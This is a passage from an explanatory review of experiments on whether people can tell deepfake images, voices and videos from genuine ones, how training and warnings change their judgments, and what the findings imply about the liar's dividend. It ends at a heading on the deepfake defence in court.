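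Training people to spot fake images might make them more suspicious of other media without improving their ability to detect fakes there, so they could reject more genuine recordings. Geissler and colleagues raise this possibility. They also raise the opposite risk, that people trained on images could feel falsely secure about video and sound. In their first experiment, the group that practised with feedback reported confidence of 74 out of 100, compared with 68 for the untrained group, but was no better at recognising fakes. The difference in confidence could be due to chance, but higher confidence without better detection would be a concern.

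To test whether training carries over from pictures to voices, researchers could train half of the participants on pictures, have everyone judge real and cloned voices, and compare the two groups' hit rates and false alarm rates.

### Later dates

Guo and colleagues invited their 524 participants back after five months, and 342 retook the test they had taken just after training, without seeing the training again. Across 20 comparisons, covering each generator, kind of training and test format, changes in average scores ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 points. None of the falls was statistically significant.

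This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out some loss. Each comparison included about 34 people, who each answered ten questions. After correcting for 20 comparisons, a group's score would probably have had to fall by nearly ten points for the drop to be statistically significant, and most groups gained less than that from general training. People who remembered the training may also have been more willing to return.

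The returning participants also judged 20 single images they had never seen and scored about as well as on the repeated test, so they weren't relying only on memories of particular pictures. But nobody judged the new images without training, so there is no way to tell how much training helped. The images may have been easy enough for untrained people to do well too. Guo and colleagues say the new images weren't matched to the earlier ones and treat the result as only descriptive.

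People might also have learned something from seeing AI pictures online for five months, even without a course. An untrained group that took the same tests on both dates would have shown how much.

Geissler and colleagues had such a group and tested everyone again after two weeks, using images they hadn't seen before. In both experiments, people given tips with pictures had at first been 13 points better at recognising fakes than people given no lesson. After two weeks, the gap was 5 points in the first experiment, which was no longer statistically significant, and 9 points in the repeat, which still was. None of the other lessons had a significant effect after two weeks in either experiment. The benefit therefore fades, but it probably doesn't disappear within two weeks.

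The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Guo and colleagues' participants watched a video and answered practice questions with explanations, and after five months 62% of them said they remembered at least some of the content. Geissler and colleagues' participants read a few short pages. The benefit of longer or more active training may last longer. Testing this properly would require one experiment with both kinds of training, an untrained group, and new, matched images at each date.

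### Ordinary viewing

All the participants in these experiments knew that their task was to find fakes, and they had time to look. The analysts spent an average of 27 seconds on each picture, and StyleGAN3's skin patterns show only when somebody zooms in. People scrolling through a feed rarely look that long or zoom in, so they might not use the skill even if they have it. Training might also have a benefit that these tests miss, if it reminds people that what they see could be fake. Nobody seems to have trained people and then measured whether they noticed fakes without being asked.

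Geissler and colleagues also asked whether participants would share each image on social media. In the first experiment, untrained people were willing to share 15% of the fakes they had recognised as fake, compared with 6% to 9% for people who had been given tips with pictures, the game or the paragraph about generators. This difference had disappeared two weeks later, and it didn't appear in the repeat experiment. With or without training, people were willing to share about a quarter of the fakes they mistook for real.

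Because fakes are rare in ordinary viewing, whether tips with pictures are worth giving to the public depends mostly on how they affect judgments of real pictures. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 pictures someone sees are fake, and that the person judges each one as carefully as participants did in Geissler and colleagues' first experiment. Without a lesson, the person would catch six fakes and mistake 159 real pictures for fakes. After tips with pictures, the person would catch seven fakes and mistake 198 real pictures for fakes, a gain of one fake for about 40 more false alarms. At the rates in the repeat experiment, the same lesson would also catch one more fake but add only about two false alarms. Neither experiment measured the effect on judgments of real pictures precisely.

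## Are people becoming more doubtful of genuine recordings?

Listeners in a 2026 test called genuine voices fake more often than listeners did in a similar test in 2021. In other experiments, people doubted genuine videos more after a warning about deepfakes. Neither result shows that the public has become more doubtful, because the two tests differed in ways that could explain much of the gap, and most of the experiments measured doubt within minutes of the warning.

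### Two listening games

Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, ran an online game in which players heard one English voice clip at a time and judged it authentic or fake. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran the game again with newer voice generators. In both versions, players could replay each clip and play new rounds as often as they liked. After each answer, the game showed them whether the clip was authentic and how a detection program had classified it.

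| | 2021 game | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Answers | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Voice systems behind the fakes | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d' | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong call the change a "skepticism shift". In their view, people hear the flaws in fakes about as well as they did in 2021 but increasingly distrust authentic speech. They suggest the main danger of modern fakes may be that people lose trust in genuine audio.

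The d' and c values, which are calculated here from each game's overall rates, support only part of that reading. The negative c means that players in 2026 leaned slightly towards "fake", whereas players in 2021 had no leaning. But d' also fell by about a quarter, so players had become worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real recordings. The next table separates the two changes:

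| | Fakes called fake | Real recordings called fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | 73% | 27% |
| If only the leaning had changed | 76% | 31% |
| If only d' had changed | 68% | 32% |
| 2026 game | 71% | 36% |

False alarms rose by nearly nine points. About five of those points come from poorer discernment and between three and four from the new leaning. The hit rate looks stable because poorer discernment lowered it while the new leaning raised it.

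These figures treat all the players as one listener, which usually makes d' slightly too small and gives more weight to people who played many rounds. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large across so many answers, so it matters what else changed between the games.

### What else changed between the games

In 2021 the real recordings all came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection that researchers built for testing software against fake speech. In 2026 they came from three other collections. ASVspoof 5 contains crowdsourced speech. In-the-Wild contains speech by 58 celebrities and politicians taken from online videos, according to Hugging Face's *In-the-Wild* page. In LJSpeech, one woman reads aloud from books.

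Any of these could sound more artificial than the 2021 recordings. In Tan and colleagues' test, the rate at which people mistook real photographs for fakes varied by more than 20 points depending on what the photographs showed, far more than the gap between the two games. LJSpeech is a particular problem because developers often use it to train voice generators. Several of the 138 systems have "ljspeech" in their names, so players probably heard imitations of this reader's voice, learned that they were fake, and then had to judge her real recordings.

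The answers released on Hugging Face (2026) list the source of each real clip, so researchers can check whether one collection caused most of the false alarms. But as far as the sources show, the two games had no real recordings in common, and a comparison over time needs shared recordings.

Müller and Choong say that each clip had a 50% chance of being real, but their results imply that only about 35% of the answers concerned real clips. Players were right about 64.1% of real clips and 71.2% of fakes, so an even mix would have produced an overall accuracy of 67.7%. The reported figure is 68.7%, which requires a real share of about 35%. The results for groups of voice systems imply the same share. Players gave 8,929 answers about the two hardest groups and recognised 65.4% of those fakes, against 74.9% of the others. For the average to be 71.2%, there must have been about 22,900 answers about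 fakes, or 65% of the total. In the sample of 100 answers that Hugging Face displays, only 25 concern real clips.

If about two thirds of the clips were fake, the feedback could have taught players to answer "fake" more often. People adjusted to the share of fakes in Josephs and colleagues' test, which gave feedback, but not in the one by Groh and colleagues, which gave none until the end. In signal detection theory, someone who wants as many right answers as possible should set c at the natural logarithm of the ratio of real to fake items, divided by d'. Here that gives:

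c = ln(0.35 / 0.65) / 0.92 = −0.67

The players' c was −0.10, so slight learning would be enough to explain all of it. However, the 2021 game may also have shown too many fakes, which would make this explanation much weaker. Accuracy on real and fake clips was almost identical that year, so the mix can't be worked out from the overall score.

Both games also favoured difficult fakes. The chance of hearing a given voice system fell as players got better at spotting it, according to this weight:

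weight = 1 − accuracy / 1.03

A system that players caught 99% of the time had a weight of 0.04, and one they caught half the time had a weight of 0.51, so the harder system came up about 13 times as often. (The constant 1.03 is from 2021; the later paper uses the same formula but doesn't state the constant.) Both games used the same rule, so it doesn't bias the comparison directly, but neither hit rate describes an ordinary mix of fakes. Together with the feedback, the rule could also have made players more suspicious as they played. A player who has just learned that several natural-sounding voices were synthetic has good reason to doubt the next one, even if it is real. Comparing first-round answers, which players gave before any feedback, would show how suspicious they were at the start.

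The mix of voice systems changed as well. The table shows five of the ten groups in the 2026 game, with d' calculated from the overall false alarm rate of 35.9%:

| Voice systems | Fakes recognised | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | 0.6 |
| Language models adapted to produce speech | 65.9% | 0.8 |
| Older sequence-to-sequence systems, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.0 |
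| Flow-matching systems, such as F5-TTS | 76.8% | 1.1 |
| Fakes from the ASVspoof 5 collection | 85.9% | 1.4 |

The average therefore stayed stable despite a decline on the commercial and language-model voices that people are now most likely to hear. Results on older systems are some evidence that listeners have changed. In 2021, players were right only 50% to 60% of the time about a system based on Tacotron 2, which was among the hardest in the game. In 2026, players caught 75% of the fakes from that family of systems. Greater suspicion or experience would explain the improvement, but the two games didn't use identical systems, so it may have another cause.

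Finally, the players selected themselves, and nobody knows how many took part in both games. The 2021 analysis included only people who had played at least ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis required only five. Players completed about 32 rounds on average in 2021 and 20 in 2026, and accuracy improved with practice. Among those in the 2021 game who played at least 20 rounds, it rose from 67% in the first ten to about 80% afterwards. In the 2026 game it was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people past their fifteenth. Beginners thus did about equally well in both years, but the 2021 players then improved much more, presumably because the quirks of 13 systems are easier to learn than those of 138.

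The two games therefore can't be compared "head-to-head", as Müller and Choong suggest on the project web page for *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2026). The later players did reject more genuine speech, but it is unknown whether they were more distrustful before they started.

### Whether other tests show the same leaning

Other voice experiments provide a rough check. The table arranges them by year of publication:

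| Test | Real voices called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | 27% | 1.2 | 0.00 |
| Mai and colleagues, 2023 | 32% | 1.1 | −0.07 |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 33% | 0.7 | +0.09 |
| 2026 game | 36% | 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Ivory and colleagues, 2026 | 44% | 0.2 | +0.06 |

False alarms rise steadily down the table, but response bias (c) moves back and forth around zero. Sensitivity (d') mostly falls, meaning listeners generally found it harder to tell real voices from fake ones. People who can't tell the difference will reject more real recordings even if they are no more suspicious. The tests also used different material. Ivory and colleagues' clips were especially short, which could explain that study's high false-alarm rate without any change in listeners.

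Some studies find the opposite tendency, to accept media as real. Müller and Choong report that San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, found a general tendency to call clips real. Their 54 listeners judged speech in Spanish and Japanese and were right 59% of the time. Kim and Kim also note that several studies across different media suggest a bias towards accepting material as authentic.

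People may also feel more suspicious than they act. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, large majorities of both groups said they would choose "AI-generated" when they couldn't decide. Yet each group correctly accepted about 80% of the real images, and their answers imply a c of about +0.3 in one group and +0.5 in the other, a clear leaning towards "real". The paper describes a crisis of trust, which fits what participants said but is the opposite of how they judged the images.

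### What warnings do to belief in real videos

Experiments can show what causes doubt, because researchers randomly assign what each person sees. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether a general warning makes Americans disbelieve real political videos. The warning, placed directly above a video, said that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. It didn't say that the video itself was fake.

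In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped version, and half of each group saw the warning. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but a useful warning would have raised suspicion mainly of the fake.

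The second experiment showed only a real video of a real politician. In the 2002 footage, Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues chose it because the position was unusual for his party and few people knew about it, so viewers might reasonably suspect a fake. The analysis covered 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican. Without the warning, 24.2% agreed that the video was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who saw the warning. The average shift was only 0.26 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but people who saw the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

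The warning therefore left some people less informed about a true fact. But a notice that begins with "WARNING" and appears above a clip encourages viewers to apply it to that clip, whatever the rest of its wording. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, often long before they watch a particular video, and that the effect may fade. They add that deepfakes of politicians were uncommon when they ran the experiments in 2020, so greater exposure might change the result. The wording and examples probably matter too, as with training that raises false alarms. Geissler and colleagues argue that brief lessons on specific flaws can avoid the side effect, but their data don't settle whether such lessons do.

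A newer study is the closest thing to a replication, but its results differ. The three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, with 175, 275 and 223 people, included a general warning that deepfakes exist. It had no effect on whether viewers thought the video was a deepfake. Each experiment was small enough to miss an effect like the ones Ternovski and colleagues found, though it is less likely that all three did. People may also already know that deepfakes exist, so a general warning no longer affects them. Every video in these experiments was a deepfake, however, so they didn't test whether the warning casts doubt on genuine recordings.

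### What seeing a deepfake does to trust

The most widely cited evidence that deepfakes damage trust comes from a 2020 experiment, which Vaccari and Chadwick summarise for general readers in *Deepfakes are here*. The researchers showed each of 2,005 British adults one of three versions of the fake Obama insult, and a third of viewers were unsure whether he had said it. Two versions were short clips, of four and 26 seconds, that did not reveal the video was fake. The full version also showed the comedian who had supplied the voice.

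Hiding the trick didn't make people more likely to believe the insult, which 15% to 17% of every group believed. But it left more people uncertain: 35% and 37% of those who saw the short clips that hid the trick, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version. Uncertain participants also reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after adjusting for the trust they had reported earlier.

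The claim that deepfakes lower trust rests on this result, and the effect is tiny. A hidden deepfake left about 8.5 more people in 100 uncertain, and uncertain people trusted social media news about 0.175 of a step less, so the average loss of trust was about 0.015 of a step (0.085 × 0.175). The researchers found no other effect on trust. The link between uncertainty and trust is a correlation, because they randomly assigned people to videos but couldn't assign them to feel unsure.

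The experiment had no group that saw a genuine video or no video at all, so its results could equally mean that revealing a deepfake reassures people, which Vaccari and Chadwick mention as a corollary. Participants also didn't judge any real recordings, so the experiment can't show that deepfakes make people doubt them. According to the headline on their summary, such videos erode trust in "all news media", but the researchers asked only about news on social media. Chadwick (2020) complained in *New article* that Washington Post editors had changed the headline, which "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

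Few researchers have tested the effect on genuine material since then. The 2025 review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* found eight studies in which deepfakes measurably affected people's beliefs. Only two of them, one by Vaccari and Chadwick and one by Ahmed and colleagues, concerned beliefs about authentic information. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, seeing deepfakes of public figures affected how people perceived real information about them.

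Two experiments from 2026 address the question more directly. In *seeing is not believing*, people who started with labelled AI videos were less confident afterwards and reported more doubt that the human-made videos in the second part were authentic. This is direct evidence of doubt about genuine material, but the doubt may have been reasonable, since viewers had just learned that the study contained AI videos and could expect more of them. The second part contained no fakes, so the experiment can't show whether the extra doubt would have helped people catch any.

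Choi (2026), in *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*, studied what happens after people struggle to decide whether a piece of celebrity news is real. The difficulty lowered their confidence in their own judgment, which made later, unrelated news seem less credible. The later news was also fake, so the added doubt was helpful in this case. The same loss of confidence might make people doubt real news too, but Choi's experiment didn't test that.

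Doubt also depends on whose behaviour a recording shows. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. General distrust would affect recordings of both parties, so this pattern looks more like people rejecting unwelcome evidence, as they did long before deepfakes gave them a new reason to.

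### Calling a clip fake and ceasing to believe it

A false alarm rate of 36% in a listening game doesn't mean that people reject a third of the genuine recordings they hear in everyday life. Players lose nothing by calling a real voice fake. They know that many of the clips are synthetic, don't know the speaker and have no other way to check. Someone who gets a voice message from a friend expects it to be real, may recognise the voice and can ring back. When Groh and colleagues said nothing about fakes, listeners were suspicious of only 8.6% of genuine sound recordings.

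A person's verdict on a recording can also differ from what they believe about the event it shows. *Beyond Credibility* argues that finding an item credible at first differs from genuinely believing a falsehood, and that most deepfake research has measured the former. The same distinction applies to doubt. In the experiments with fake confessions, the general warning did not change viewers' verdicts on the video, but it lowered their belief that the person was guilty, an effect that a test recording only "real" or "fake" would have missed.

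People do sometimes reject genuine recordings, though individual cases don't show how often. Ternovski and colleagues describe two from 2021. In January, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake. In the other case, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off the squad. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

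## What do these results imply about the liar's dividend?

Poor discernment makes a false denial harder to refute by eye, but it doesn't show that false denials work. Measuring the liar's dividend means comparing what people think of the accused with and without the denial, and discernment tests include neither an accused person nor a denial. A few other experiments include both. In those, politicians benefited from denying written reports of a scandal, but the results for video are mixed.

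### The argument in five premises

The liar's dividend is the last harm Chesney and Citron list in *Deep Fakes*. The others arise when a fake convinces people of something that never happened, but this one arises when a liar denies the truth. Chesney and Citron thought deepfakes could help a liar in two ways. The liar could make a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, though somebody may expose it. Or the liar could simply call the genuine recording a deepfake. They expected this excuse to become more credible as people learned about deepfakes, and to give people a reason to reject recordings they didn't want to believe.

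This was a prediction, made before anyone had run an experiment on it. Most of the evidence about denials now comes from two teams. Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested 182 people, mostly students, whom they recruited through a survey platform and German-language social media. The argument depends on five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

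| Premise | Who has tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People know that convincing fakes exist | Pollsters; Schiff and colleagues | Well supported |
| People can't settle whether a clip is genuine by looking or listening | Researchers who run discernment tests | Supported when people have only the clip to go on |
| A denial lowers belief in the clip | Schiff and colleagues; Grohmann and colleagues | Mixed |
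| Lower belief helps the accused more than silence or an apology would | The same two teams | Denials helped against text; unclear for video, and the role of belief is uncertain |
| Corroboration doesn't undo the effect | Schiff and colleagues, in one experiment | Little evidence, and what there is points the other way |

The easiest premise to accept is that people know media can be faked. In Schiff and colleagues' surveys, the share of respondents who had never heard of software that produces fake videos fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, though part of the drop may be because a different company supplied the later respondents. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) cites an August 2023 poll in which 85% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, *AI is making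 it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' worry that voters would start doubting what was real as well as falling for fakes.

### How much "it looks real to me" is worth

Discernment tests mainly help show whether people can tell by looking or listening if disputed media is real. Tan and colleagues' participants judged 64.2% of real photographs and 34.6% of synthetic ones to be real. By Bayes' rule, a judgment that a photograph is real therefore multiplies the odds that it is genuine by 64.2/34.6, or about 1.9. A judgment that it is fake multiplies those odds by 35.8/65.4, or about 0.55.

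| Belief that the item is genuine | After "it looks real to me" | After "it looks fake to me" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 83% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |

A viewer who is 90% sure that an item is real has odds of 9 to 1. If the item looks real to them, multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of about 17 to 1, or 94%. Suppose instead that the accused person's denial has lowered the viewer's confidence to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If the item still looks real, the odds rise to 1.9 to 1, or 65%, so the viewer regains 15 of the 40 points lost to the denial.

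That result applies only to viewers who correctly judge a genuine photograph to be real. About 36% of people who look at one think it looks fake, and their belief that it is genuine drops from 50% to 35%. The average belief among everyone who looks at a genuine photograph rises from 50% to only about 54%. If four people judged independently and all said "real", a viewer's belief would return to above 90%, but people tend to make the same mistakes about the same items, so a real group would need to be larger.

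The example assumes, among other things, that the viewer hadn't looked at the item before the denial. Usually people see a clip first and hear the denial later, so their 90% already reflects that it looked real. Counting that impression again would use the same evidence twice, and a second look would add less than the table suggests.

The example also assumes that the denial doesn't change how people judge the photograph. A denial probably makes them more inclined to answer "fake". If it moved Tan and colleagues' participants half a standard deviation in that direction and left their d' unchanged, they would judge about 45% of real photographs and 19% of synthetic ones to be real. A judgment of "real" would then be stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that a photograph is real by about 2.4, but more than half of people would judge a genuine photograph to be fake.

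The multiplier of 1.9 belongs to one set of photographs. Other tests give very different values:

| Material | Real items judged real | Synthetic items judged real | Multiplier | A viewer at 50% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (Kim and Kim) | 86% | 15% | 5.6 | 85% |
| Political speeches on video (Groh and colleagues) | 86% | 28% | 3.1 | 75% |
| Photographs from disputes (Tan and colleagues) | 64% | 35% | 1.9 | 65% |
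| Voices, clips of about five seconds (Barrington and colleagues) | 67% | 39% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Voices, clips under three seconds (Ivory and colleagues) | 56% | 49% | 1.1 | 53% |

The portrait rates come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. If someone falsely claimed that a real, well-lit portrait was AI-generated, viewers would be fairly good at judging it, but listeners' impressions of a short voice recording would be almost no help. A liar can also claim that the newest and best generator made the image or recording. Participants judged about half of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image to be real, so if a liar blamed that generator, a viewer's impression that a portrait looks real would multiply the odds that it is real by only about 1.25.

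#### How far a denial should move anyone

The 90% and 50% figures are invented, and the drop between them is large. For a denial to justify that drop, the listener would have to think a denial nine times as likely when the recording is fake as when it is genuine. But guilty people also deny things. Suppose everyone denies a fake recording of themselves, and half of people deny a genuine one. A denial should then only halve the odds that the recording is genuine, from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which leaves the listener 82% sure it is genuine.

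By this reasoning, the excuse that a recording is fake should lose value as more liars use it, because a denial is then weaker evidence about whether the recording is real. Chesney and Citron instead expected the excuse to gain value as more people learn about deepfakes. Both effects could occur at once, and arithmetic can't show which is larger.

Education might not increase the dividend either, if it teaches people to tell real items from fake ones. In the repeat of Geissler and colleagues' training experiment, a person's judgement that an item looked real multiplied the odds that it was real by about 2.6 if they had no lesson and 4.4 if they had read tips with pictures. A viewer who initially thought an item was 50% likely to be real would move to 72% without the lesson and 81% with it. But Ternovski and colleagues' general warning only made people doubt a genuine video more. Goldstein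 and Lohn recommend teaching the public to discern the truth, not just to be sceptical. They also suggest explaining the logic of the liar's dividend, so that people are less likely to take a denial at face value.

### Denying a written report and denying a video

Schiff and colleagues used real stories about four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Participants read about the remarks or, in two of the experiments, watched a video of them. Some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a false claim of misinformation that the researchers attributed to the politician. The claim either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

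The table shows the gain in support compared with no response, in standard deviations:

| Scandal | Claim that the truth is uncertain | Claim that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

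A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical participant from the median level of support to about the 58th percentile. In the February 2021 text group, 44% of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either claim. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among supporters of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party.

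Denials of videos worked in only one of four comparisons. With roughly 420 people in each video group in 2021, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.1, so it doesn't prove that the denials had no effect. But the gains for text were significantly larger than those for video in the same experiment, so the format, or something that went with it, made a difference.

The wording of the denial also differed between text and video. Participants who had read about the scandal saw a politician deny that the story was true, while those who had watched it saw a politician claim that the video was a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to forge it. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder to believe. Grohmann and colleagues add that participants found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have come across before.

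The contrast between text and video complicates the link between discernment and the liar's dividend. Denials worked best against written reports, which give readers nothing to inspect. If denials work less well against video because people trust what they see, that protection might disappear as people learn how little their eyes can tell them. This is the most worrying way to read discernment results, and it is consistent with the only significant video result, which came from the later experiment, when awareness of deepfakes was higher. But that experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it used a different pool of participants. Schiff and colleagues couldn't tell which difference mattered.

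#### Support without disbelief

Chesney and Citron's argument depends on people doubting the evidence, but the politicians often gained support without any measurable loss of belief in the scandal. Three of Schiff and colleagues' experiments found no significant change in belief. The researchers suspected that their question was ambiguous, because "I believe the story" might refer to the scandal or to the politician's account of it. In a fourth, text-only experiment, they asked whether the politician "really said" the quoted words. Agreement was 44% among people who saw no response, 36% among those who saw the claim about uncertainty, and 35% among those who saw the claim that blamed opponents.

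A denial can therefore lower belief, at least when the evidence is a written report. Schiff and colleagues suggest that voters might also see a politician who denies a story as strong, or as sharing their dislike of the mainstream media. Neither reaction depends on whether people can tell a real video from a fake one, so getting better at that wouldn't remove it.

It is also unclear whether claiming misinformation works better than an ordinary denial. In the October 2021 experiment, participants read about a scandal and then saw an apology, a simple denial or the claim about uncertainty. The claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It produced only 0.06 more than the simple denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues point out that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than it has always been, or that fear of misinformation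 may now make even a plain denial more effective.

### A deepfake claim compared with an apology

Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that denials fail against video. In early 2024 they showed each participant a real English-language clip of one of two US state politicians, from Texas or Connecticut, speaking in a slurred and halting way. They asked participants to imagine seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement attributed to the politician that either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

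Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, then rated the video from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Average rating | After the apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership, Connecticut politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video manipulated, Texas politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
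| Video manipulated, Connecticut politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points, about one standard deviation and roughly five times the gains that Schiff and colleagues found for text. It also raised suspicion of the video by nearly a point. Viewers then leaned towards thinking the Texas politician's video was manipulated and were close to undecided about the Connecticut politician's. This is the best evidence so far that a false denial can make people doubt a genuine video.

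But Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings, or about a sixth, came through the belief that the video was manipulated. The true share may be larger, because they measured that belief with a single question and noisy measurement makes a link look weaker, but most of the gain still seems to come from something else.

The apology is the most likely source. Slurred speech can have several causes, so the video alone doesn't establish that the politician was drunk, but an apology for the incident does. The experiment therefore compared a politician who had admitted to being drunk at work with one who hadn't. Some of the 1.22 points must reflect the harm done by the confession, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of the lie. Grohmann and colleagues chose an apology because it was once the usual response to video evidence,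 and they recommend adding a group that sees no response.

#### Whether the two teams disagree

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Schiff and colleagues mostly found no gain from a deepfake claim over silence, while Grohmann and colleagues found a large gain over an apology. Both results would follow if a deepfake claim does about as well as silence and an apology does much worse than either.

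Schiff and colleagues' text experiments are a reason to be careful with that explanation, though. In them, claiming misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations and silence by 0.17 to 0.21. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that apologising did no worse than staying silent, and perhaps better. What the politician apologised for may account for the difference, but nobody has tested this. Apologising for an offensive remark can show regret, while admitting to drunkenness at work confirms a reason to doubt someone's competence.

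The experiments also differed in their participants. Grohmann and colleagues' participants couldn't vote for either politician, didn't know them and probably had little reason to care what happened to them. Most were judging slurred speech in a foreign language, and Cooke and colleagues found that people are slightly worse at spotting fakes in languages they don't speak fluently. American voters might have trusted the video more, or they might have rallied behind a politician from their own party. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would have to show the same video to one group of voters and vary what follows it: silence, an apology, a simple denial or a deepfake claim.

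Neither team tested sound recordings, although many well-known denials concern leaked audio. Listeners' impressions are also least reliable for voices. Goldstein and Lohn mention an Indian politician who in 2023 dismissed embarrassing recordings as AI-generated, but research teams agreed that at least one was authentic.

### When the clip isn't the only evidence

Tan and colleagues' test left out most of what a court would use to check a photograph: the case file, testimony, other exhibits, the record of who had handled the evidence, and the history of the people involved. If any of these establishes whether the photograph is real, it hardly matters that viewers can't tell by looking.

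The only experimental evidence on corroboration comes from a text-based part of Schiff and colleagues' work. In April 2021, the claim about uncertainty raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain disappeared when a fact-check rejecting the claim followed it. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the gain was small and only borderline significant. The fact-check also came immediately, whereas in real life it might come days later or never reach the people who heard the denial.

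In a case from Sudan, online commenters rejected a politician's denial mostly without forensic help. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked conversation he took part in was an AI fake, but later investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% expressed trust. Some commenters cited his reputation or demanded that he stand by his words. Others argued that AI couldn't yet produce overlapping voices, insider jokes and local slang.

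Mohamed warns that comments are an uncertain guide to beliefs. The most-liked comments on a political post don't represent the public, and people who believed Ardol may have had no reason to reply. But the case shows that a denial can fail even when listeners aren't especially good at detecting fakes, because they also judge the person making the denial. The argument that AI isn't good enough won't last. It was reasonable in 2023 but has become weaker with every new voice generator, whereas an argument based on a politician's record doesn't depend on the technology.

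In September 2025 a video appeared to show someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of a White House window. Bennett (2025) reported in *Time* that President Trump called it "probably AI-generated". According to Newsday, Trump argued that the windows were heavy and sealed shut, but his press team had seemed to confirm the video hours earlier by attributing the scene to a contractor. Trump then told reporters, "If something happens that’s really bad, maybe I’ll have to just blame AI."

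The forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign of AI in the video. Newser's *Trump, WH Stories Differ on Items Tossed Out Window* quotes him as saying that the shadows were physically consistent and that the flags moved naturally. Viewers therefore had an official explanation and an expert's analysis as well as the video itself. The incident shows that a president was willing to use the excuse, but not that it worked, because nobody appears to have measured what viewers believed before and after he spoke.

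The vaguer a claim that media is fake, the harder it is to check. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the violence but didn't say which images he meant. His claim may have been true of some, since fabricated and genuine images can circulate together. But experts can't examine images he didn't identify, and viewers might apply the claim to genuine ones. Goldstein and Lohn expect politicians to favour such indirect claims, or to leave the denial to supporters, because being caught would then do them less harm.

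#### The deepfake defence in court

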